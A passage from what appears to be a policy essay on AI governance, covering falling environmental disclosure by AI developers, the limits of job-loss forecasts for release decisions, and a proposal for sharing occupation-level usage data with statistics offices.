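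Nobody can set a sensible ceiling without figures, and developers have become less willing to provide them. On Reuel and colleagues' 3-point scale for environmental reporting, Meta averaged 2.75, Google 1.13, OpenAI 0.29 and Anthropic zero. Average scores across the industry fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Developers had reported this information before, so technical difficulty probably doesn't explain the decline. However, the companies that rent computing power to some developers don't always tell them where a data centre is, which makes reporting harder.

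### Job loss

Making a model's release depend on expected job losses would require a forecast that nobody can reliably make. Tests of the model alone can even mislead. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a workplace where good test results might have led managers to expect AI to save time, but observers found that employees took on more tasks and worked more intensely. The paper recommends studies that follow many organisations over several years. Such studies take far too long for a release decision but are suitable for guiding public policy.

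The evidence also arrives late. According to the World Internet Conference report, the Bank of Korea found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, with 268,000 of those jobs in industries highly exposed to AI. Establishing this took four years of records, and the bank still can't separate the effect of AI from other causes.

Developers could shorten the delay by sharing usage data that only they can observe. Every three months, they could give national statistics offices a breakdown by occupation of the tasks people hand over entirely to the models and the tasks they only get help with. Statisticians could compare this data with payroll records and publish the results without naming customers. The main difficulties would be protecting users' privacy and persuading companies to share commercially valuable data.

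Governments would decide what to do with the information, and could set some triggers in advance. For example, they could automatically provide extra money for training and wage subsidies if hiring of young people in an occupation fell 15% behind hiring in comparable occupations for a year while AI use in that occupation was rising. A government wouldn't have to prove that AI caused the gap, because people who can't find a first job need help whatever the cause. The money might come too late or pay for poor training, but voters could hold a government responsible for that, which they can't do with an AI company.
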